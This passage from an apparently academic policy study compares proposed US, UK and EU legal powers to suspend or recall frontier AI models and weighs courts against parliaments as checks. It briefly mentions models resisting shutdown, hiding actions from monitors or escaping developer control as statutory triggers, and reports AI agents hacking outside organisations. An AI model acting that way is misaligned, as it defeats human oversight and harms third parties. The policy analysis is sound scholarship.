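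A simple sunset clause could make things worse, though. If all of section 8 lapsed, its ban on stopping models by other means would lapse too, and the government would go back to stopping them by letter under ECRA. A better clause would end the power to issue orders but keep the ban.

### Stops on other grounds

That ban is the bill's exclusivity clause, which addresses the condition that there be no way to bypass the rules. Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could limit a developer's work on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such an action only if it expressly referred to section 8. A developer could ask the court in Washington to block an action that broke this rule.

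The developer would not have to wait 45 days to go to court, because the bar on early review applies only to provisional orders. A developer could therefore reach a judge sooner if the government ignored section 8 than if it used it. If the Act had been in force in June, Anthropic could have gone to court that weekend and argued that Lutnick's letter was in effect an emergency order. Sacks's public statement that the model could serve as a cyber weapon would have supported that argument.

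But the clause covers only measures that officials take wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary's letter in June relied on other legal grounds, including the possibility that foreign military-intelligence services might use the models. If a secretary repeated that explanation, or gave none, the developer would have to prove the real reason. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk would probably fall outside the clause too, because it was based on fears about how the company might behave towards the military.

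This gives officials an odd incentive to cite a less serious danger. An official who believes that a model could kill thousands of people must give reasons, offer a hearing and meet deadlines. But an official who claims only that the model might be useful to a foreign spy agency can send an is-informed letter, which requires none of these things and may never expire.

Widening the clause is hard because Congress would not want to stop officials from enforcing sanctions or fraud laws against AI companies, and because some fears about foreign spies are well founded. Congress could instead require the section 8 procedure for any federal order that shuts down a frontier model because of what the model can do, whatever reason the official gives. Courts would still have to decide some awkward cases, but an official could not avoid the procedure by citing a lesser danger. Without such a change,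 the under secretary's "tools at our disposal" would remain available for much the same threats, and a developer would have reason to stay on good terms with the officials who hold them.

### An under secretary in one sentence

The bill gives most of its regular work to a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write the rules for developers' safety plans, license the auditors, receive incident reports and adjust the thresholds. The bill creates the post in a single sentence among its definitions and specifies only that the commerce secretary makes the appointment. It has no section setting up the office, no budget for it and no special power to hire technical experts, although several major regulations would be due within 180 days.

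Critics also object that the under secretary, unlike the other under secretaries of commerce, would not need Senate confirmation. This may be a leftover from the earlier draft. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would have given a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing Commerce Department body, under a director appointed by the secretary. The sponsors later dropped the centre from the bill and gave its director's duties to the under secretary.

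Confirmation matters to republicans because it gives elected representatives a say over who holds power and a chance to question that person in public beforehand. The objection has less force for emergency orders, because the secretary, whom the Senate does confirm, makes the decision and may ignore the under secretary's advice. The lack of independence is more troubling here, because the only adviser the secretary must consult would owe the job to the secretary. The lack of staff is also more troubling, since an office without experts could not tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, and its written findings would be only as good as the tests behind them.

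### The AI Kill Switch Act

On the same day, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, just after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models. According to Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the Act would let the Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, order emergency action against dangerous AI systems. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) adds that companies would have to build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their systems. Section 8, by contrast, presupposes that a developer can obey an order.

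The main difference is that Homeland Security could issue an order only after an incident, such as a model resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. These thresholds are lower than those in the FRONTIER Act, but outsiders can check whether an incident has happened more easily than they can check a claim about a present risk. The drawback is that the department would have to wait for the harm. In June, the government's public case rested on a partner's demonstration of a way past Fable 5's safeguards, which would probably not have counted as an incident.

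Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could appeal within 48 hours, and the department would have to decide within five days of receiving the appeal. This is much faster than the FRONTIER Act's hearing, and would have produced an answer in about the first week of the June shutdown. The company would again be appealing to the department that gave the order, however. The Kill Switch Act also sets no end date for an order and no procedure for deciding when to lift one, so a company that lost its appeal would depend on the department's goodwill to lift the order.

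The Kill Switch bill would not close off other routes. The Commerce Department could still send letters under ECRA, and Homeland Security would have its own power as well. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause could block some Kill Switch orders, because the Kill Switch bill does not refer to section 8. A combined bill could take the five-day appeal and the duty to build an off switch from the Kill Switch bill, and the expiry dates and exclusivity clause from the FRONTIER Act.

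### Progress in Congress

Neither of these powers exists yet. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced, and that neither had taken further action by early September. According to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026), one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to debate and amend the bill that month and to add rules on containing models.

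On September 16, ten House members, including Obernolte and Trahan, wrote to the chamber's leaders urging them to move AI legislation at once and calling the recent incidents "warning shots" (Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The next day, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. The president also remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

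## Court or parliament as the check: Anthropic's draft bill and Britain's proposed power to stop

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary stop a model before a judge reviews the decision. In October 2026 Anthropic, which had lost two models because of a letter in June, proposed a rival draft that would make the government persuade a court before blocking anything. In Britain, ministers and members of Parliament (MPs) have been discussing powers over AI for which ministers would answer mainly to Parliament. Republican theorists disagree about which check does more to stop a government from dominating people.

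### A judge's permission first

Politico published Anthropic's draft on October 16. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes 37 unfinished pages with no sponsor, an empty findings section and alternative titles. The text never mentions Anthropic, but Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, soon confirmed that the draft was Anthropic's. He said policymakers had asked to see the company's proposals in the form of a bill, in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

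The draft covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Its grounds for blocking a model are similar to that Act's. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

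To act on these grounds, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. Unlike a 45-day provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, this suspension would begin only after a judge had agreed that there was an emergency.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would also decide every question "without deference" to the department. A careful explanation is usually enough under the "arbitrary and capricious" standard, but here the official would have to convince the judge that the conclusion was right. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

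If this had been the law in June, Howard Lutnick could not have shut off Fable 5 with a letter that gave no reasons, and the verbal evidence that Anthropic complained about would have done little to persuade a judge. But if David Sacks was right that the model could be used as a cyber weapon, it would have stayed online while government lawyers wrote their petition and a judge read it.

### "Harder" than what?

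The draft angered people who had considered Anthropic an ally. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as "on the defensive". Hashim argued that the draft might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model from the public than it is now. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft requires the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it alone. A sensible judge would probably weigh both, since the second harm is the reason for the petition, but the developer's lawyers could argue that Congress had left it out on purpose. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

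Today it takes only a letter to stop a model, so making that harder is not a fault in itself, at least for a republican. The critics' objection about evidence is stronger. Outside evaluators would grade each model every 180 days and would have to warn the department of an imminent risk within 72 hours. But they could certify themselves, the developer could pay them, and the department could never set standards for their work. Charlie Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, adds that an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information inside the company.

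A department in that position could lose cases it ought to win. A demanding judge is a good check on officials who have plenty of information and might misuse it, but when officials have little, the judge mostly protects the developer, and the people whom the model endangers must rely on the developer's good sense. Anthropic's draft guards more carefully against domination by the state than against domination by companies, as one might perhaps expect after June.

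Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He promised new wording to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's capacity to shut down a model. He offered only further dialogue on the burden of proof. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds, which Anthropic had copied from California law.

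He also said that the draft "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls", but Stanciuc reports that it bars every other agency and official from suspending a model. If the bar does not cover export controls, Lutnick could send the June letter again, and the department would need a judge only when it chose the court procedure. The draft would then fail the condition that there be no way round the rules. If the bar does cover export controls, the critics are right that the draft would take away the government's fastest tool. Anthropic will have to specify in a revised draft whether the bar covers them.

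### What British ministers could do

Britain has no statute on the safety of frontier AI. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and suggested that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Breese also quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating this. The government has instead added clauses to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is already before Parliament and protects essential services such as energy, water and health care.

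On October 12, Narayan told MPs that the government would consider how the bill could deal with AI (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* (Telecompaper) dates the resulting clause to October 19 and says that regulations and an industry consultation will follow. The stated aims are modest. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Narayan on reporting serious incidents and near misses, reducing AI risks to essential services and making sure that someone can review what went wrong.

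The powers look larger in a critical article by Smith (2026), *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Ministers could inspect AI companies, test their systems, require developers to run their own tests and penalise those who refused. An American developer could fall under the clause as a "critical supplier" if a British energy company used its model. Smith worries that this will slow the arrival of new models, and cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in Britain compared with the United States.

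None of this is a power to stop a model. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes the nearest thing in the bill, a set of amendments from August. They would let a senior minister, on national security grounds, order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier, or to restrict, disable or remove its products. Martin does not mention AI models, but if the supplier were an AI developer, hospitals and power stations could lose its model while everyone else kept it.

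The minister would have to publish a notice that an order existed, but the notice need only name the company that received it. The supplier need not get a copy, and the minister could forbid the recipient to discuss the order. British courts could in principle review the order, but a supplier is unlikely to challenge an order it has never heard of. These powers adapt those Britain used against the Chinese company Huawei in British mobile networks, but they omit some of the openness that the earlier law required.

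The Labour backbencher Alex Sobel proposed a true shutdown power, with support from Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs. His amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would allow regulations letting a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that the AI system had helped to compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Within seven days, the minister would have to give Parliament the reasons and take steps to arrange a debate in both Houses.

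Parliament could debate the shutdown but could not vote to cancel it. The High Court could cancel or vary ministers' actions and award compensation, but the amendment allows this only if ministers had gone on to use enforcement powers, for example by closing premises or switching systems off themselves. A company that obeyed the first direction would have to rely on ordinary judicial review. The House had not considered the amendment by June 3. Members of the House of Lords were still calling for emergency powers of this kind in September (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*).

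The question came back in November, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of eleven MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report identifies ten gaps in British AI policy and recommends ways to fill them. One gap is that the government has no legal right to examine a model. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, has access to models only because developers cooperate. The committee points out that this does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Developers' cooperation also does not guarantee access for a foreign testing body. Muncaster reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing frontier models, and that the institute had only recently resumed its tests.

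The committee also identifies the lack of a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment as a gap, which suggests that it did not think the October clause had supplied one. It takes the opposite view to Anthropic on who should hold such powers. It wants "Government, accountable to Parliament", to decide which risks society should accept, with advice from researchers.

A British court can still quash a minister's order, or the regulations behind it, if the minister has exceeded the powers in the Act, acted irrationally or followed an unfair procedure. Unlike an American court, it cannot strike down the Act itself. If an Act violates human rights, the court can only declare this and leave Parliament to decide how to respond. Parliament can repeal any of these powers, and either House can reject the regulations that ministers make under them, but the Houses hardly ever do so. The House of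 Commons last rejected regulations in 1979.

### Judges as editors, or as rulers

The best argument for relying on courts, as Pettit does, is that elections are a clumsy way to control particular decisions. Voters choose between parties every few years, on hundreds of issues at once, so they cannot use an election to tell a minister that one order against one company was unfair. A judge can, and a judge who does not need votes can do it even for a company that everybody dislikes. Pettit similarly argues that independent commissions should draw electoral boundaries, because politicians should not draw the boundaries of their own seats.

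Judges also have power, but Pettit compares it to editing. On his account, they work only on a text that others have written, and only when somebody brings a case.

The political theorist Richard Bellamy, in *Political Constitutionalism* (2007), and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in "The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review" (2006), think this is too lenient toward judges. People who care about rights still disagree about what those rights require. When a court strikes down a law on such a question, the judges disagree too, and they settle it by majority vote within a small group that citizens cannot remove. Waldron objects on grounds of political equality in general, while Bellamy makes the republican argument that people who must accept the judges' answer are under a power they do not control.

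Equal votes, by contrast, give everyone the same small share of control. Bellamy also thinks that competition between parties does much of what Pettit expects courts to do, because a party that wants to keep its majority has to go on listening to groups it would rather ignore. Courts hear people who can pay for lawyers and show that a decision affects them directly. Anthropic could afford to sue the Pentagon in courts on both coasts at once, but someone who lives near a power station and fears what a model might do to it would struggle to get a hearing in either.

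Adam Tomkins, in *Our Republican Constitution* (2005), is concerned with the everyday control of ministers as well as with statutes. He regards that control as Parliament's job and traces the idea to seventeenth-century England, when Parliament was trying to control the king. The judges gave Parliament little help. In 1638 they ruled, seven to five, that Charles I could demand money for ships without Parliament's consent in an emergency, and that he alone could decide whether there was one. Parliament declared the ruling void three years later.

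Parliament can still call in the prime minister to explain a policy that has not yet harmed anybody, which no court can do. On November 30, 2026, MPs publicly questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. Burnham set out four principles, beginning with the ability to tell when an AI system is going wrong and to intervene. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, asked whether the leading laboratories would go along with these principles. Burnham replied that the principles drew on direct talks with the laboratories, including Anthropic.

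Pettit's defenders can reply that the government often controls the Parliament that is meant to check it. The governing party usually has a majority in the Commons, and it holds seven of the eleven seats on Byrne's committee, whose reports are not binding. Smith complained that the government had introduced the October clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, which left only one day when anyone was likely to examine it. Tomkins blames this problem on party discipline, which he would like to weaken. He may be right, but anyone writing an AI law now has to rely on Parliament as it is.

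In one well-known case, the judges did better. In 2001 Parliament let ministers imprison foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Three years later Britain's highest court declared the law incompatible with human rights, partly because it spared British suspects who posed a similar threat. Lutnick's letter also restricted only foreigners, for whom no elected legislature was likely to speak up. The court's declaration left the law in force, but Parliament replaced it within three months. The case supports both sides, since judges found the fault and Parliament had the last word. Bellamy has defended the British system of declarations on roughly that ground.

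Dzoba argues in *Guarding Against Imperium* that Pettit underestimates how much more influence elected legislators have than ordinary citizens, simply because of their position. Dzoba wants citizens to have their own means of checking legislators and affecting laws directly. If this is a problem for Pettit, it is surely a bigger one for Bellamy and Tomkins, who ask legislators to do more of the controlling.

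The dispute is narrower when applied to AI licensing. Waldron objects to judges striking down statutes, but says he does not object to review of what officials do. He and Pettit could therefore accept a court that reviews an order against one model, under a law that elected representatives can change. Tomkins would be more reluctant, but he too could accept a judge who holds a minister to the words of an Act.

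One provision in Anthropic's draft is a problem because it requires the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model. The judge would have to decide how much inconvenience to millions of users justifies leaving a model online that might help somebody kill fifty people. That is a decision about which risks a society should accept, and Waldron would want legislators to make it. Congress could do so by setting the level of risk in the statute and leaving the judge to decide whether the evidence shows that a model has reached it.

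### The cost of waiting

Review can come before or after the government acts, and American safety law has examples of both. An inspector who finds an imminent danger in a factory cannot close the factory. The labor secretary has to ask a federal court for an order, and an order issued without hearing the employer can last only five days. In a mine, the inspector can order everyone out at once, and the operator can then challenge the order before an independent commission. Cimino had the factory rule in mind when he compared Anthropic's draft to occupational safety law. Mowshowitz prefers something like the mine rule. He argues that the harm from an ordinary workplace accident is limited, while a mistake with frontier AI may be permanent, so the government should follow a formal procedure to take the model down first and let the company challenge the decision quickly afterwards.

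A check before the act has an advantage for republicans, because a secretary who needs a judge's agreement cannot stop a model at will, while one who only has to answer for it later can do so until then. A court that acts only afterwards may also find nothing to review, either because the threat of an order secured compliance or because the order ended before the court could consider it, as in Legion LegalTech's case.

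The value of a prior check depends on what the judge hears. In an emergency, the judge may have only hours to decide and may hear only from the government, perhaps through a sworn statement that a model can design a pathogen. Few judges would refuse, and a judge who nearly always agrees provides little control. The same judge could ask better questions a week later, with the developer's engineers present.

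Waiting for the court to rule on the petition also leaves the developer alone to decide whether the model stays online, and the people it might harm have no say. Barring officials from ever acting without a judge reduces their power but not the developer's. A republican who worries about private domination has to consider both, which makes a delay of a few hours much easier to justify than a delay of a month.

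It also matters which acts can be undone. Anthropic could restore access to Fable 5 after the government withdrew its order, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are on thousands of computers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee therefore treats irreversible release as a separate gap. If a developer plans to publish weights, a check after publication comes too late to protect the public. The law could require a few days' notice and let a judge decide before publication. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the government could act first, provided that a court heard the case within days. Even then, a small company that loses its only product for a month may go out of business before it can win its case.

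One workable rule for such models would let an emergency order take effect at once but make it lapse on the seventh day unless a judge confirmed it. The judge would have to hear both sides and would not defer to the department. Under that rule, the June order would have ended on June 19 unless Lutnick had shown a court some evidence by then. This keeps most of the appeal of Anthropic's draft without leaving a dangerous model online while the case is argued. It also gives officials seven days of power that nobody outside the government has approved. A strict republican would consider that too much, though a government would probably not accept less in an emergency.

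Sobel's amendment would let the High Court award compensation, so a company could continue its case after a shutdown had ended, and ministers could not escape a ruling by withdrawing the order. But a court can only review an order that somebody has made or asked for. If a minister is too timid to stop a dangerous model, or too friendly with its developer, there may be nothing to bring before a judge, and it will be up to Parliament to ask why.

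## The EU AI Act: published rules enforced by the European Commission

The European Union already has a power like those that Congress and the British Parliament are still discussing. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act, which became law in 2024, has let the European Commission, the EU's executive, make a developer take a model off the European market. This power brings the Act within AI licensing in the broad sense, even though developers don't have to ask permission before they release a model.

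A developer facing such a demand can rely on published rules, written reasons, a hearing and an appeal to a court. Anthropic lacked most of these in June. Other people affected by the same decision have much less protection, and voters have only indirect control over the officials who make it.

### Which models the Act covers

The Act's strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same figure as in Anthropic's draft bill. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, using criteria in an annex such as the model's size, its benchmark results and the number of businesses that use it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington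 think tank CSIS, compares the Act with American state laws and finds that the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a model reaches the threshold, or once the developer knows it will. The developer may argue that its model is exceptionally harmless, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. This is roughly the compromise Lovett's definition suggested, with a known goal and a published number that officials can update. The designation criteria are much looser than the number, so a developer whose model is below the threshold cannot be sure the model will stay outside the class.

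### From a question to a recall

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information about these models. Under Article 92, its AI Office, which enforces the rules for models, can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It must first consult a board of national representatives and give the developer its reasons. A procedural regulation of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, allows evaluators as much access as the developer's employees have, including to the model's weights. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

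Article 93 gives the Commission the power to stop a model. "Where necessary and appropriate", it may request a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but oddly the clause on recalls, the strongest measure, has no such requirement. EU courts would still insist that a recall be proportionate, so the Commission could hardly order one for a minor breach such as late paperwork. Although the Act calls these measures requests, a developer that refuses one risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

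Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on product safety checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before taking it. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and give the developer access to its file, with some protection for confidential documents.

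The procedural regulation adds an emergency power that deserves more suspicion. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. The Act's articles on models do not mention interim measures. The Commission added this power in rules that the Act required it to adopt on evaluations and on "procedural safeguards" for fines. A committee of national officials backed the rules, but the European Parliament had no vote on them.

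The Commission could argue that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the procedural regulation only explains how it can do so quickly. A developer could argue the opposite in court. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, handled this better because legislators wrote the power to order interim measures into the statute and required every order to run for a specified period. Neither Article 93 nor the procedural regulation's paragraph on interim measures sets an end date.

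### What the Commission has done so far

Legislators amended the Act in the summer of 2026, shortly before these powers began. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, some of them to August 2028. The Commission's consolidated text shows no changes to the articles behind the powers over models, which cover classification, information, evaluation, recall and fines.

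The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). As of early December, requests for information were the only new power the Commission was publicly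 known to have used on model developers.

These incidents happened while the companies were testing their models, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at that stage. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied that the Act is product legislation, centred on when a company puts something on the market. A recall would do little about a model that is not for sale, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict internal use. Until a court settles the question, the Commission makes the initial decision about how far its own power extends.

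Most of the Commission's influence may never produce a decision that a court could review. The AI Office describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as "a first tool of choice" in a European Commission note on its enforcement powers. Starting with dialogue is sensible, but outsiders do not learn what the Office and the developer agree. Article 93 also lets a developer offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter. EU competition law requires the Commission to publish a summary of similar proposed commitments and invite comments, but Article 93 does not require it to consult anyone besides the developer.

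### A developer's appeal

A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask it to reconsider, but only after six months and only with new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. This is a weak form of contestation because the waits are long and the same officials decide each time.

The courts offer more, because a company that receives a binding decision has two months to challenge it before the General Court in Luxembourg and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. An American developer can sue on the same terms as a French one. The judges can annul a recall if the Commission gave inadequate reasons, skipped the hearing, misread the Act or got the facts wrong, though they allow it some latitude on complicated technical questions. They have full control over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase.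 An exporter refused a chip licence under ECRA has no comparable way to challenge the refusal in court.

The drawback is that judicial review is slow. An ordinary case takes the General Court about a year and a half, and large ones can take far longer. The Commission fined Intel in 2009 for abusing its dominance of the chip market, and Intel finally won its challenge to the fine in 2024. A decision stays in force during the case unless the court's president suspends it. The president can do so within weeks or even days, but the company must show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and losing money rarely counts unless it threatens the company's survival. A large developer could therefore win its case after being shut out of the European market for the whole useful life of its model.

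### Companies that build on a model

Many businesses sell products that run on somebody else's model, as Legion LegalTech did with Fable 5. Article 89 gives these "downstream providers" a right to complain to the Commission that a model's developer has broken the rules. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks complainants for reasons and, where possible, evidence. A complainant cannot force the Commission to open proceedings for a fine, but if a complaint leads it to do so, it must let the complainant comment before it closes them without imposing one.

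A downstream company can use this route to argue that the Commission should do more about a developer, but not that the Commission has gone too far. If the Commission withdrew a safe model, a company whose product depended on it would have to go to court, where it would probably have no right to sue.

### The clementine rule

Under the EU treaties, a private party can challenge a decision addressed to somebody else only if it is of "direct and individual concern" to that party. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in 1963, after the Commission refused Germany's request to charge a lower duty on imported clementines and an importer called Plaumann sued. The court held that a decision concerns people individually only if something peculiar to them sets them apart, much as if the decision had named them. Plaumann lost because anyone could start importing clementines.

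Anyone can build software on a model too, so a company in Lyon that lost its main product when the Commission withdrew a model would be directly affected but would struggle to show that the decision singled it out. An ordinary user would have even less chance, and so would someone who feared the model and wanted the Commission to act. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji could not challenge the EU's climate targets as too weak. The judges reasoned that climate change might affect each of them differently, but it affects everyone in some way.

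Francis Jacobs, an adviser to the court, pointed out in 2002 that this rule is perverse, because the more people a measure harms, the less likely it is that any of them can challenge it. The court kept the rule and left it to the member states to change the treaties. In 2009 they relaxed it for some general measures, so a developer caught by a lower computation threshold might now be able to challenge the change directly. Users still could not, because the change would not affect their legal position.

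Users have few other options. Individuals can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but it excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out model developers' duties. A ChatGPT user could complain that the chatbot does not disclose that it is an AI, but not that OpenAI failed to test the model behind it. National authorities accept complaints from anyone, but only the Commission can enforce the model rules (Marcelin 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). The European Ombudsman can investigate the Commission for maladministration but can only recommend a remedy. A user injured by a model may be able to sue the developer for compensation, which puts some pressure on the developer but none on the Commission.

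Legislators might be able to widen access to the EU courts without amending the treaties. The courts have sometimes let third parties sue when the law gave them a formal role in the procedure, as it does for complainants in competition cases. American nuclear licensing gives some outsiders a right to be heard. If the AI Act gave users' organisations a similar right before the Commission recalled a model or accepted a developer's commitments, they might also be able to sue.

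### Sixty scientists

The Act also creates a scientific panel, which is a limited check on the Commission because it can warn the Commission but cannot require it to act. The panel's 60 independent experts, most of them academics, serve renewable two-year terms. Article 90 lets them send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert needs the votes of a majority of the panel, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), and must give reasons. The Commission "may" then use its powers.

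The Commission accurately calls the panel an "expert advisory body". A contestatory body hears challenges and either changes decisions itself or can have them changed, but the panel takes no complaints from developers or the public, it cannot suspend a measure, and the Commission need not act on its alerts. The Commission also chooses the panel's members, who include Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. Because the alerts are about dangerous models, the panel has no formal opportunity to object that the Commission has overreacted.

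The panel started late even as an adviser. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before it could use its own enforcement powers. The Commission announced the panel's appointment on June 1, 2026, two months before those powers began.

The panel would be more useful to a republican with a small change to the Act, requiring the Commission to publish each alert, with secrets removed, and answer it in writing within a month. The panel would still have no veto, but the Commission could no longer ignore a warning in private.

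### Who controls the Commission

The Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a rule it makes under authority from the legislature. Before such a rule takes effect, the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit, have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. Either can block the rule alone, though Parliament needs a majority of all its members. Either can also take back the Commission's authority to make such rules. In 2019, the Council used such a veto to block the Commission's rules on how connected cars exchange data.

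The delegation lasts five years and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. A republican would prefer a sunset clause, under which it would expire unless renewed. The veto covers only general rules, so neither Parliament nor the Council can block the designation or recall of a particular model. This keeps politicians out of individual cases.

The Act is arguably the closest any enacted law has come to the republican ideal for AI. Elected legislators wrote it, its main criteria are public, and the Commission has to give reasons and defend them before judges it does not control. It restricts access to Europe's own market, whereas American chip controls reach a sale between two companies in Singapore. Pettit would not mind that the AI Office is unelected. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik defended the EU as a whole on similar grounds in 2002, arguing that it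 mostly does what unelected bodies do in national democracies, but is more tightly constrained.

Critics argue that voters cannot hold the Commission to account. National leaders propose its president, and the Parliament, which Europeans elect, approves the choice. Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. It has never done so, though one Commission resigned under that threat in 1999. Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix replied to Moravcsik in 2006 that a democracy needs an opposition that can replace the people in power, and that EU elections do not offer one. Bellamy, who distrusts judges as a substitute for votes, argued in *A Republican Europe of States* (2019) that national parliaments should have more control, because Europe consists of many self-governing peoples.

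The Commission's role in legislation strengthens this objection. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. If the AI Act turned out to give it too much power, Parliament and the Council could not amend the Act until the Commission proposed a change. In Pettit's terms, developers can edit what the Commission does, but Parliament and the Council need its cooperation to act as authors and revise the law.

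The Commission's distance from voters matters more when it fails to act than when it orders a single recall, because a developer who objects to a recall needs a court more than an election. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office needs more expertise and political backing. If the Office took no action against a dangerous model, the developer would have no reason to sue, users would have no right to, and the panel could only send another alert. Parliament can take the Commission to court for failing to act, as it did with the Council over transport policy in the 1980s. But Parliament would have to show that the Commission had a duty to act, and Article 93 provides only that the Commission "may" do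 so.

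## Nuclear licensing: who may contest a licence

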